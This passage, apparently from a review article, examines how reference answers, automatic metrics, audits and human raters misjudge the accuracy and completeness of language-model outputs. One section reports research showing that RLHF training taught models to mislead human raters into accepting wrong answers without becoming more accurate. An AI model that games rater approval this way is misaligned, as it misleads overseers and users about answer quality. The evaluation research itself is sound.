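| GPT-3.5, trained further on the company's analyses | 83% | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5, with access to relevant documents | 47% | 100% | 67% |
| Human analysts | 89% | 89% | 53% |

The model with the best precision had a recall of 98%, yet the specialists judged none of its analyses comprehensive. It had learned from the company's own past analyses, so it was good at producing the entries in the reference. The specialists probably wanted an explanation as well. For every model, the share of analyses they judged comprehensive was identical to the share they judged a reader could act on, which suggests that they treated the two as much the same. If so, their verdicts and recall measured different qualities.

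The study found no statistically significant difference between the models in comprehensiveness, which is hard to reconcile with rates of 0% and 92%. The specialists could add a threat to the reference if a model or analyst raised a legitimate one that the company had missed. They added threats raised by GPT-3.5 with access to documents in 67% of scenarios, but its precision was still only 47%. Missing entries therefore can't be the main reason for its low precision, unless the specialists overlooked many more legitimate threats.

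In *Beyond BLEU*, Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025) warn that answers with critical factual errors can get high automatic scores. They trained models to answer questions in French about plant descriptions, and a biodiversity expert rated 100 of the answers. They scored the answers with several automatic metrics, including BLEU, which measures how many of an answer's words and short phrases appear in the reference answer.

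The warning that a wrong answer can score well is plausible, since "The hairs are red" matches three of the four words in the reference answer "The hairs are white". But the examples in the paper mostly show good answers with low scores. One question was about the colour of the hairs on the underside of a plant's leaflets. The model answered that the underside has fairly dense, semi-erect white hairs, and the expert gave this 5 out of 5 for accuracy and completeness. Its BLEU score was only 1.7 out of 100 because the reference answer gave only the colour. In another example, the model correctly described the base of the leaves, as the question asked, but scored 8.2 because the reference answer also covered the tip.

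The only example with a fairly high score, a BLEU of 50.6, is a list of plant organs that leaves out the peduncle, or flower stalk. The expert gave it 5 for accuracy and 4 for completeness, so the omission is hardly a critical error.

Across all 100 answers, none of the metrics had a correlation above about 0.32 with the expert's accuracy ratings. These correlations are weak partly because the ratings averaged 4.74 out of 5, a ceiling effect that leaves little variation for a metric to predict. The paper has only one expert's ratings, so it can't show how much another expert would have agreed.

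### The same raters with two different questions

The ratings and the reference usually come from different people, so it is hard to tell whether the scores disagree because of the people or because of their tasks. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, Hempel, Sysawang and colleagues (2026) had the same two raters judge each answer both ways. The questions, taken from 25 reviews of medical evidence, covered background such as how a spinal condition develops without treatment. Chatbots from around 2023 answered them, and the raters compared the chatbots' answers with those in the reviews.

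The raters gave the answers an average of 4.48 out of 5 for having a comprehensive structure that addressed diverse aspects of the topic, but only 2.86 for agreeing with the review's own answer. Although the agreement score is a rating rather than a count of matches, it depends on a reference in much the same way as recall does. The same group of raters gave both scores, so the difference can't be explained by one group being more lenient than another.

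Answers that disagreed with the review were often not wrong. The raters found no contradictions, factual errors or fabrications in three of the five answers that got the lowest possible score for agreement. They also recorded valid additions in 18 of the 25 answers. An answer about weight gain in pregnancy, for example, mentioned a higher risk of neural tube defects, which the review had left out and one rater confirmed from other sources. The count of 18 is generous, because in some notes the raters wrote only that the chatbot's answer was easier to read, and for several answers only one rater saw an addition.

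The chatbots deserved some of their low scores for agreement, because they tended to give general background where the reviews gave a specific answer. One rater noted that an answer about radiotherapy for breast cancer added information about cosmetic results but did not say what studies had shown, which was the question. As in *Tree-of-Concerns*, the difference was in level of detail, but here the model's answer was too general rather than too specific. A matching rule loose enough to accept every such difference would miss this fault.

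### When the gap changes the ranking

A gap between human and reference-based scores matters less if it is the same size for every system. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, tested five systems on two sets of factual questions with short answers. They scored the answers by word matching, which looks for the reference answer in the system's output, and then judged the answers themselves. They used the same reference answers for both, even some they knew to be wrong, so acceptable answers missing from the references explain little of the gap. Almost all of it comes from the matching rule. For example, word matching rejected "September 8, 2010" because the reference was "8 September 2010".

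On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the human scores were 7.4 to 8.1 points higher than the word-matching scores for all five systems, so both methods gave the same ranking. On Natural Questions, which is meant to reflect what people want to look up, the gap ranged from 9.7 to 17.0 points, and two systems changed places. FiD, an older system that gives very short answers, scored 59.2% by word matching, and ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 scored 57.9%, but the human judges put ChatGPT ahead, at 73.0% to 68.9%. ChatGPT wrote longer answers, which could more easily express the right answer in words that did not match the reference answers.

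The paper has another table of human scores for Natural Questions, which ranks GPT-4 first and Bing Chat second, while word matching reverses that order. This table is probably wrong, because it gives GPT-3.5 a human score of 70.3% and a word-matching score of 50.7%. The two methods would then have to disagree on at least 19.6% of its answers, but the paper reports elsewhere that they disagreed on 15.2%.

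Using a language model to match answers to references made the ranking worse. GPT-3.5, scoring answers against the same references, put Bing Chat last on Natural Questions, with 54.1%. Wang and colleagues think the extra information and unusual formatting in Bing Chat's answers may have led GPT-3.5 to misjudge them.

The choice of formula can change the ranking too. MARG came fourth on overlap with the real peer reviews. Xu and colleagues also calculated another reference-based score, in which GPT-4o gave each matched criticism 1 to 5 points for how closely and specifically it agreed with the reference, and each unmatched criticism zero. MARG came first on this score, as it had with the human raters, while Llama-3.3-70B, which had led on overlap, tied for last. Both scores used the same outputs and reference, so MARG's low place on overlap reflects the formula as much as the reference.

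Paired scores like these show the size and direction of a gap, but usually not its cause. When Xu and colleagues let Llama-3.3-70B look up related papers, its average rating for soundness rose from 2.85 to 3.55, while its overlap with the peer reviews rose only from 16.3% to 16.4%. The model may have found good criticisms that the reviewers had missed. It may also have made the same criticisms in more detail, which raises soundness ratings but not overlap. Or perhaps references to other papers made weak criticisms look more convincing to the raters. To find out, someone would have to check the unmatched criticisms against the papers.

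## Audits of answers that the reference marked wrong

In an audit, people check answers that an evaluation marked wrong against the source text or other evidence and count how many were right. If a model's measured precision is p and the auditors accept a share a of the answers marked wrong, its corrected precision is p + (1 − p) × a. For example, if the measured precision is 60% and the auditors accept half of the answers marked wrong, the corrected precision is 60% + 40% × 0.5 = 80%.

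A correct answer can fail to match the reference because the reference doesn't contain it, because the reference is wrong, or because the two express the same fact in different words or at different levels of detail. Evaluators need to know which of these happened because they should add missing answers to the reference, remove wrong entries from it, and improve the matching rule when only the wording or level of detail differs.

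Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2023) give examples of each in *Revisiting Relation Extraction in the era of Large Language Models*. In relation extraction, a model extracts facts from a text and lists them in a fixed form, such as (Bill Nelson, works for, NASA). The usual matching rule counts a fact as correct only if it is identical to one in the reference.

- **Missing from the reference:** A news sentence mentions Waco, Texas, and President Bush's ranch in nearby Crawford. The reference records only that Texas contains Waco, so the model's additional fact, that Texas contains Crawford, counted as an error.
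- **Wrong in the reference:** Another sentence mentions "U.S. Ambassador Vernon A. Walters". The reference records that Walters lives in the US, which the sentence doesn't state. The model answered that Walters works for the US.
- **Different wording or detail:** A patient became severely breathless after an injection of the drug goserelin acetate, and the doctors considered this a flare-up. The reference lists the side effect as "flare", and the model gave "severe dyspnea", the medical term for breathlessness.

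### Early audits of language models

Wadhwa and colleagues gave GPT-3 12 worked examples and asked it to extract facts from two datasets: ADE, medical reports of side effects, and CoNLL, news sentences about where people live, whom they work for and similar relations. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then judged the extracted facts that had no exact match in the reference. They accepted 51.67% of these "false positives" on ADE and 50.27% on CoNLL.

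On a third dataset, drawn from the New York Times, the workers accepted only 36.9% of the answers marked wrong. These answers came from Flan-T5 because GPT-3 had done badly on this dataset. Wadhwa and colleagues had trained Flan-T5 on examples from the dataset, so it had probably learned to match the reference's wording. Fewer of its correct answers would then be marked wrong just because they were worded differently.

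The workers also judged the reference entries that the models had missed. On ADE, they decided that GPT-3 was right to leave out 32.61% of the entries it missed. Entries like these lower measured recall.

After the corrections, GPT-3 was slightly ahead of the best earlier system, with an F1 of 76.5% against 75.4% on CoNLL and 82.7% against 82.2% on ADE. However, the earlier systems' scores appear to come from unaudited exact matching. Wadhwa and colleagues argue that exact matching may be appropriate for those systems, since they were trained on many examples and produce standardised outputs. This is reasonable, but the leads are only about a point or less, so the ranking would reverse if an audit found that just a few of the older systems' correct answers had been marked wrong.

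In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by re-judging every system's answers. They put 301 questions from Natural Questions to 12 systems, which gave 1,490 distinct answers. Two of the researchers judged each answer without knowing which system had written it or whether it was already in the reference. They could use a search engine. A third researcher settled the 202 disagreements. The team then added the accepted answers to the reference and rescored the systems.

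| System | Accuracy by exact match | Accuracy after re-judging |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% |

Accuracy rose by 24 points on average. InstructGPT, another early OpenAI model, gained the most because it tended to write long statements, which can't exactly match a short reference answer. It rose from second-last to first when given examples to imitate, and from last to joint fourth without them. DPR and EMDR², which look up passages in Wikipedia and give short answers, gained 13 and 20 points.

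Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 accepted answers that had not matched:

- 50.3% had the same meaning as the reference answer in different words, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar".
- 20.6% answered questions with several valid answers or parts. One question asks for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, and the reference did not include the Postal Service.
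- 15.0% were at a different level of detail, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960".
- About 14% involved an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer. For the largest ethnic group in Mexico, the reference gives "K'iche", but the correct answer is "Mestizos".

Wording was therefore the main problem for these short factual questions, unlike in the *Tree-of-Concerns* audit, where level of detail mattered most. However, 15.0% may understate the role of detail, because Kamalloo and colleagues treat "the 16th century" for "1524" as an equivalent way of writing a number when it is also a less detailed answer.

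They also tested seven of the systems on an older set of questions, CuratedTREC, whose references are text patterns that allow some variation in wording. Human judgement raised accuracy on this set by only 9.9 points on average. The questions were different too, so the patterns may not fully explain the smaller increase.

Exact matching is almost useless when a model chooses all its own wording. In *GENRES*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to list as many facts as it could find in a text, with no fixed set of relations. Exact-match precision was 0.4% on CDR, a set of medical abstracts, and 0.0% on NYT10m, a set of newspaper sentences. When a language model checked the facts against the texts, it judged 96.8% of them to be supported on CDR and 84.0% on NYT10m.

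The checker was the same version of GPT-3.5 that had extracted the facts, so it may have repeated its own misreadings. But even a large error in its verdicts would leave true precision far above zero. It also marked only 84.1% of the reference's own facts on NYT10m as supported by the texts, almost the same share as for the model's facts. Some of the reference's facts are clearly wrong, such as one that gives Toronto as the place where Barrick Gold, a company, "lived".

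### When the reference is wrong

Errors in a reference limit how high a model can score. If 5 of 50 reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 90%. A few such errors can account for most of a very strong model's apparent failures, but they hardly affect a weak model's score because it loses most of its marks through its own mistakes.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in a test of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write programs, solved 49 of them. With 50 calculations, each correct answer that the key marks wrong lowers the score by 2 percentage points.

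The test's design prevents many false mismatches. Physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways, so Chandra and colleagues specified values for the physical quantities and asked for numbers, which removed most differences in wording. Each problem also has a definite answer that a model can't easily guess, and other physicists can redo the calculation if the model and the human solution disagree.

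Even so, two of the questions did not fully specify which conventions to use, and different conventions lead to different numbers. An answer key with only one of these numbers would count the others as errors. Chandra and colleagues found this problem only after the final runs, through an automated analysis of the answers, and widened the key to allow the conventions that the models had used. A later model that used another valid convention would still be marked wrong.

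Showing that a reference is wrong is harder when it records people's judgements about a text. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, re-examined labels for whether a summary of a news article contains a hallucination, meaning a claim that the article doesn't support. They had two models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, label the same summaries. Two of the researchers then adjudicated cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree, covering all 41 in the QAGS-C dataset and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

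The adjudicators judged that the summary contained a hallucination in 82.93% of the conflicts on QAGS-C and 73.00% on SummEval. Many of the original labels had already marked one, so these percentages are not the shares of labels overturned. The paper's figures imply that the adjudicators overturned 22 of the 41 labels on QAGS-C (54%) and 78 of the 100 on SummEval. Most of the changes (16 of the 22 and 56 of the 78) marked a hallucination where the original label had none. Either the original annotators missed errors or the adjudicators applied a stricter standard.

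With the new labels, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 86.0% to 90.2%, and Gemini's rose from 87.7% to 96.2%. The table shows where the gains came from, in numbers of summaries.

| Who disagreed with the original label | Conflicts | Labels overturned | Change for GPT-5 Mini | Change for Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 21 | 15 | +15 | +15 |
| Only Gemini | 8 | 6 | −6 | +6 |
| Only GPT-5 Mini | 12 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
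| Total | 41 | 22 | +10 | +20 |

There are only two possible labels, so when one is overturned, any model that disagreed with it is now correct. The two models' average accuracy rises if both disagreed with the label and stays the same if only one did, because the other then loses a correct answer. The adjudicators' decisions therefore could not have lowered the average. Nobody re-judged the 194 summaries on which both models agreed with the label, so any mistake that all three shared still counts as a correct answer.

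The size of the rise is more informative than its direction, because the adjudicators could have rejected every challenge to the labels. The adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of the 21 cases where both models disagreed with the label. But they had seen the models' reasons and the words each model had marked as unsupported, and Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that this could have influenced them. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the final label was decided by a majority of five votes, including one from each model.

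Some of the SummEval conflicts may not involve errors. Three experts had scored each summary's consistency with the article from 1 to 5, and the dataset labels a summary as hallucinated if any expert gave it less than a 5. In 29 of the 100 conflicts, both models classified a summary as free of hallucination when the dataset did not, and the adjudicators agreed with the models in 21 of the 29. A less strict rule for combining the experts' scores might have resolved some of these without an audit.

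### Answers broader or narrower than the reference

Answers that are broader than the reference need a different check from answers that are narrower. If the reference is "1608" and the model's answer is "the early 17th century", the reference shows that the answer is true, and the auditor only has to judge whether it is precise enough to be useful. If the reference is "1960" and the answer is "July 4, 1960", the auditor has to look up the full date elsewhere, because the month and day could be wrong.

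The "early 17th century" example comes from *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models can combine facts about historical dates. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether answers matched the reference, and one of the researchers re-judged a sample of its decisions. Gemini accepted "early 17th century" for 1608, but the researcher rejected it because the study's guidelines allow an error of only one year. Which verdict is better depends on the purpose of the question. The century is enough to determine whether something happened before the French Revolution, but not whether it happened before 1605.

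Gemini was too strict more often than it was too generous. The reported rates for 225 of the decisions imply that Gemini accepted 83 answers, 9 of which the researcher rejected, and rejected 57 that the researcher accepted. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so these rates don't apply to the whole test. Telling such a judge to be more lenient would probably correct some of the 57 rejections, but it could also lead the judge to accept more vague dates.

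In *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), the model judge was again stricter than people. The study tested models on questions that the public had sent to South Korea's fire agency, with the agency's official replies as the reference. GPT-4o judged whether answers were correct and sufficiently comprehensive, and two of the researchers judged answers with the official reply and the relevant regulations in front of them. The researchers accepted 72.0% of the answers and GPT-4o accepted 62.1%. GPT-4o rejected an answer that the researchers accepted in 10.80% of cases, and accepted one that they rejected in 0.90%.

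Chae and colleagues give two explanations for the rejections. Some answers agreed with the official reply but were not specific enough, and people accepted them anyway. Others were more detailed than a short official reply, and GPT-4o seems to have treated the extra material as a fault.

One question was whether some parts of a vehicle ramp open to the outside air can do without fire detectors. The agency replied that the ramp might fall under an exemption for places, such as barns, where air flows in from outside, and it recommended asking the local fire station. The model listed this exemption and seven others, including those for bathrooms and for places with ceilings at least 20 metres high. The researchers accepted the answer because the list was correct and useful. GPT-4o's rejection is also defensible, because the person asked about a ramp and would still have to work out which exemption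 applied.

The 0.90% includes an answer about inspections of military buildings whose approval date is unknown. The official reply was to ask the Ministry of National Defense, while the model recommended checking the regulations or asking the fire service. The researchers marked the model's answer wrong but defended it as sound advice in the paper's commentary. Evidently, people can judge an answer differently when they write down their reasons than when they score it.

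Long answers to factual questions can include extra detail that a judge accepts without evidence. Kamalloo and colleagues examined 86 answers that InstructGPT gave without examples in the prompt and that their annotators had rejected. In 47 of them, they found claims that they could not attribute to any source. When given the reference answer and asked to judge these 47 answers, InstructGPT accepted 30 and GPT-4 accepted 9. A judge that sees only a short reference answer has to rely on its own knowledge to check everything else.

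Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, proposed a reference with several levels of detail, which they call GRANOLA QA. For the location of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, the most specific answer is the Barbican Centre, followed by London and then the UK. Any of these counts as accurate. A separate score for informativeness gives the full mark for the most specific level and less for each broader one:

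informativeness = exp(−λ × (i − 1))

Here i is the level that the answer matches, starting from 1 for the most specific, and λ sets how quickly the score falls. With λ = 0.5, chosen for illustration, the Barbican Centre scores 1, London 0.61 and the UK 0.37. An answer that matches no level scores zero.

One study used a language model to add broader answers to about 12,000 existing questions, and checked 124 of the questions by hand. All the added answers in this sample were correct, but 6% were trivial, meaning a model could give them without knowing anything about the subject, such as "a music label" when asked which music label represents a singer. In another 9%, the levels of breadth were in the wrong order.

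Accepting broader answers raised accuracy only slightly when models answered in the normal way. The models tended to give specific answers, which were often wrong. Asked three times when the economist Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT gave three different dates in 1958, all wrong. Yona and colleagues then had models produce several answers to each question and report only what the answers had in common, which in this example is "1958". This method raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average when the answers were scored against the broader references.

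A reference with several levels therefore helps only when the model's answer is broad enough to be true. "March 22, 1958" would still count as wrong, even though the year is right. An expert rater who gives partial credit might score that answer higher, so the two kinds of score could still disagree.

### How finely a reference divides its content

When the reference is a passage of text, evaluators first have to divide it into parts, and the score depends on how finely they divide it. Evaluators commonly score a model's summary by splitting a human-written summary into short statements and counting how many of them the model's summary contains, which is a form of recall. *QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) points out that these statements have no precise definition, so their size and content vary from one annotator to another.

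A newer method divides the reference by its verbs. For each verb, annotators write questions and answers about who did what, to whom, when and so on. News summaries had 17 of these question-and-answer pairs on average, compared with 11 statements under an earlier method. Suppose the reference contains the statement "British firm developed the vaccine", and the model's summary says only that the vaccine took 30 years to develop. The earlier method gives the summary no credit because it doesn't mention the firm, while the newer one gives it credit for what was developed but not for who developed it.

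The choice of method changes the scores considerably. Summaries by BART, an older summarisation model, contained 37% of the statements but 51% of the pairs. All five systems that Zhang and colleagues scored both ways did 10 to 15 points better on pairs. In 21% of cases, a summary contained some but not all of the pairs for a verb, so it would have received no credit for them under all-or-nothing scoring.

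Smaller entries do not explain the whole increase. Zhang and colleagues also found that their instructions made annotators more lenient in judging whether a summary contained something, and that one piece of information could earn credit under more than one verb. The finer score defines entries more consistently, but 51% is not necessarily the true share of the content that BART's summaries covered.

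Dividing the reference differently can also change which system scores higher, because it changes how much weight each part of the content gets. Suppose a reference has three entries, and a finer method splits one of them into four parts and leaves the other two whole. System A's output contains three of the four parts and one of the whole entries, while System B's contains only the two whole entries. If incomplete entries earn no credit, A scores 1/3 and B scores 2/3 with the original three entries, but A scores 4/6 and B scores 2/6 after the split.

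The size of the model's own answers affects precision in a similar way. Jiang and colleagues asked a language model how many further splits each extracted fact would allow. They scored a fact that allows n splits as e^(−n), which is 1 if it can't be split, 0.37 for one split and 0.14 for two. The facts that GPT-3.5 had freely extracted from the medical abstracts averaged 54.2%, and the reference facts averaged 98.1%. GPT-3.5's facts each held more information than the reference facts, so a fact could contain a reference entry and still fail to match it.

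Splitting every fact into its smallest parts makes matching easier, but it also changes what precision measures. Suppose a model states that a drug causes nausea, headache and hair loss, and only hair loss is wrong. Precision is 0% if the statement counts as one fact and 67% if it counts as three. Both figures are correct, so an evaluator who compares models has to split all their outputs in the same way.

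### What audits can get wrong

The share of answers that auditors accept is itself a kind of expert rating, so leniency can inflate it. Rejecting a plausible answer takes more work than accepting it, because the auditor has to find a reason. Suppose the workers who accepted 51.67% of the false positives on ADE would accept 95% of valid answers and 20% of invalid ones. The valid share would then be (51.67 − 20) / (95 − 20) = 42%. If they accepted 40% of invalid answers instead, the valid share would be 21%. These acceptance rates are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the auditors.

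What auditors see probably affects how lenient they are. Kamalloo and colleagues hid the source of each answer, which prevents auditors from favouring a particular system or the reference. Atasoy and colleagues showed their adjudicators the models' arguments, which could help them notice real errors but also persuade them of errors that don't exist. Researchers could test auditors' leniency by mixing in some answers already known to be wrong and counting how many the auditors accept.

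An audit that covers only false positives is also biased because it can't remove undeserved credit. A matching rule may accept an answer that is too vague, or an answer may match a wrong reference entry. Kamalloo and colleagues' annotators judged every answer, but the correction only added answers to the reference, so a system that answered "K'iche" to the question about Mexico would still have been marked correct.

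Two of the studies also checked the accepted answers, and their results suggest that the share wrongly accepted varies. In Yu and colleagues' sample, the researcher rejected 9 of the 83 answers that Gemini had accepted, or 11%. In Chae and colleagues' study, people rejected only about 1.4% of the answers that GPT-4o had accepted. If 60 of a model's 100 answers match the reference and auditors accept 20 of the other 40, its corrected precision is 80%. If 11% of the 60 matches are also wrong, its corrected precision is about 73%.

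Adding the accepted answers to the reference can also distort recall. In the invented example from earlier, the model gave 40 of 100 valid answers, and 20 of these were missing from a reference with 50 entries. If an audit adds those 20, the reference has 70 entries. With a perfect matching rule, the model now matches 40 of them, for a recall of 57%, although its true recall is still 40%. The measured recall is too high because the audit adds only answers that the model gave and leaves out the 30 valid answers that were in neither the model's output nor the original reference.

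Auditing the errors of only one model can make comparisons between models unfair, because the extended reference then contains that model's unusual answers but not those of the other models. Kamalloo and colleagues reduced this problem by pooling the answers of all 12 systems, but a new correct answer from a thirteenth system would still count as an error until someone checked it.

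## Experiments and field evidence on how raters judge accuracy and completeness

Raters usually overrate accuracy because they believe something false, but they overrate completeness because they don't think of what is missing. The experiments on accuracy mostly used crowdworkers and ordinary users, so they are only indirect evidence about expert ratings. More of the evidence on completeness comes from specialists, but few studies have tested why they scored as they did.

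### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether people notice fewer errors in text that sounds confident. They asked five language models to summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They used hidden instructions to change the tone of the answers, telling the models either to be cautious and uncertain, as if they did not know the topic, or to be authoritative and persuasive. Two other instructions were to use simple or complex language.

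Crowdworkers then marked which kinds of error each answer contained. To find factual errors, they were instructed to check Wikipedia or Google. Changing the tone could also change the real number of errors, so the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. They call their verdicts "expert", although they specialize in language models rather than the topics of the answers. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

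| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers found an error rate about a fifth of the researchers' when the model had no special instruction. Their rate was more than half of the researchers' for cautious answers, but about a tenth for assertive ones. The crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would choose the assertive version over the cautious one, even though the researchers found errors in twice as many of the assertive answers.

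The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers of each type, so their figures are less certain than the crowdworkers', and the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be partly chance. They also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their verdicts are not strictly unbiased. Some of the gap may come from how they combined the crowdworkers' verdicts. In the paper's first experiment, about four people judged each answer and the most common verdict counted, so an error that only one of them noticed would not be counted. If the researchers did the same here, it would lower the error rates based on the crowdworkers' verdicts, but it would not explain why the crowdworkers found fewer errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones.

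Crowdworkers can also be too harsh. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a model's answer to a different prompt. These answers were off-topic but no more likely to contain factual errors, yet the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and that it affects how they judge each kind of error. If so, raters would tend to overrate the accuracy of polished answers and underrate that of off-topic ones.

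### Answers trained to win approval

In that experiment, the assertive tone came from an instruction, but a model can also learn to be convincing during training. Developers often train language models by rewarding answers that people approve of, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, this training can reward wrong answers that look right.

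In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers from models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), on questions about long passages and on programming problems. Participants had three to ten minutes per answer, and the researchers already knew which answers were correct. The training made the models better at convincing participants but not at answering correctly. The share of wrong answers that participants accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems.

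In the formula for rater acceptance, this is a rise in f, the rate at which raters accept invalid answers, without a rise in t, the valid share. A new version of a model can therefore get higher ratings without being more accurate. The time limit probably made the effect larger, since raters with an afternoon to test a program would catch more of its bugs. But clinicians who rate dozens of chatbot answers for a study may not spend much longer on each one than these raters did.

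Hosking and colleagues found a hint of the same problem in existing models. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. The researchers treat this result as preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

### What users expect of a model

People who use a model often rate it as a whole, without checking each answer. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested how much these ratings depend on what people have heard about the model. They assigned each of 162 people to one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. Each participant first saw a web page that described a model from the same family, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the model they would actually use for a third of the participants, a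 stronger model for another third (for example, GPT-5 when they were using GPT-3.5), and a weaker one for the rest.

The participants then worked with the model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny acronyms. Before and after these tasks, they rated the model's usefulness and ease of use on a five-point scale and how intelligent it seemed on a seven-point scale.

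The descriptions changed the first ratings, as one would expect. Participants who had read about a stronger model gave it 5.46 for intelligence, compared with 4.79 from those who had read about a weaker one. After the three tasks, the two groups' ratings had moved closer together, but a gap remained. This is more striking than it sounds, because the participants with inflated expectations had worse models on average. (Nobody using the best model could be told that it was a better one.)

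The descriptions had no detectable effect on the quality of the work, which GPT-5 scored against a rubric, but participants with better models did produce better work. Morabito and colleagues also report that changes in people's opinions of the model were unrelated to the quality of their work but closely related to whether the model had met their expectations. This second finding is weaker, partly because GPT-5's scores were noisy and could hide a real relationship. Their correlation with human raters' scores was only about 0.3, about the same as the human raters had with one another. The finding is also weaker because someone who reports that a model exceeded their expectations is almost bound to have a better opinion of it than before.

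The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, which makes the evidence for their effect more convincing. But the participants rated usefulness and intelligence, and nobody asked them whether a particular answer was true, so the result doesn't show that a doctor would overlook a wrong dose because the answer came from a famous model.

### Why omissions are harder to notice than errors

A rater can doubt a false claim and look it up because it appears in the text, but an omission leaves nothing to look up.

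*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) describes experiments that measured how poorly people notice omissions from a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The diagram had six groups of causes (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated what share of failures belonged to each group, and on average they assigned 7.8% to "all other problems".

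Other participants saw a diagram that left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. People with the full diagram had assigned these three groups 39.0% of failures, so the share for "all other problems" should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%. It rose only to 14.0%. When the diagram left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, the share should have been 61.1%, but participants put it at 22.7%. They mostly reassigned the missing failures to the causes they could still see. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

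These participants estimated how often cars fail for different reasons, which is not the same as rating an answer. But someone who rates a list for comprehensiveness has to make a similar judgement about how much it leaves out. If raters make the same mistake, a list that covers half of the valid answers could look nearly complete to them. The result for mechanics suggests that expertise may not prevent this.

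### Code reviews and the problems nobody mentioned

Programmers review each other's code before adding it to a project and comment on problems they notice. In *DeepCRCEval*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) examined comments from two collections that researchers use as references for automated code review. Five graduate students with at least six years of programming experience scored 100 comments from each collection on nine criteria, using a scale of 1 to 10. One criterion was completeness, or whether a comment covered all the issues in the code. GPT-4 scored 1,000 comments from each collection on the same criteria.

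GPT-4 scored the comments about the same as the students did, or higher, on most criteria. The main exception was completeness, where the students gave the comments 7.6 in one collection and 7.4 in the other, while GPT-4 gave them 4.6 and 5.7. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding, in a limited time, issues that the comment doesn't mention.

The students' other scores support this explanation. They gave the same comments only 5.4 and 5.8 for identifying problems accurately, so they considered the comments mediocre at finding one problem but fairly good at covering all of them. This would make sense if they gave a high completeness score whenever they could not see another problem, or if much of the code had no other problems. Nobody compared the comments with a full list of the bugs, so GPT-4 may have reported problems that did not exist.

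A later part of the same study suggests that time is not the whole explanation. People and GPT-4 scored comments by six automated reviewers on code known to contain at least one significant problem. For the five older tools, the order was reversed, with people giving completeness scores of 1.0 to 1.9 and GPT-4 giving 2.0 to 3.3. A person spent about 12.5 minutes on each piece of code, or about 2 minutes per comment, compared with almost 4 minutes on a single comment in the first part.

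People therefore gave much lower scores for completeness with less time per comment. One likely reason is that they saw all six comments together, and the sixth tool, based on GPT-4, often explained the problem. For one piece of code, it pointed out that two methods acquired the same two locks in opposite orders, so each could wait forever for the other. Another tool's comment on that code was just "Why is this needed". Someone who has read the first comment can easily see what the second leaves out. However, the older tools' comments were also worse than the human comments in the first part, and the code was simpler. This comparison therefore can't separate the effect of seeing the problem from that of worse comments.

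### Scores near the top of the scale

A different problem in recent clinical studies is that almost every answer gets a high score. *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Responding to Common Misconceptions* (Gül, Çolak and colleagues, September 2026) tested seven chatbots on 30 questions about gum disease and oral hygiene. Two periodontists (gum specialists) scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Average comprehensiveness scores ranged from 4.41 to 4.90 out of 5, and average accuracy scores from 4.46 to 4.88.

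This is a ceiling effect, but some differences are still visible. Monica AI and GPT-5.5 scored 4.41 and 4.43 for comprehensiveness, significantly lower than Copilot, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4, which scored 4.85 to 4.90. However, the scale leaves almost no room to distinguish the top three. If one of them had mentioned twice as many useful points, its score could have risen by at most 0.15.

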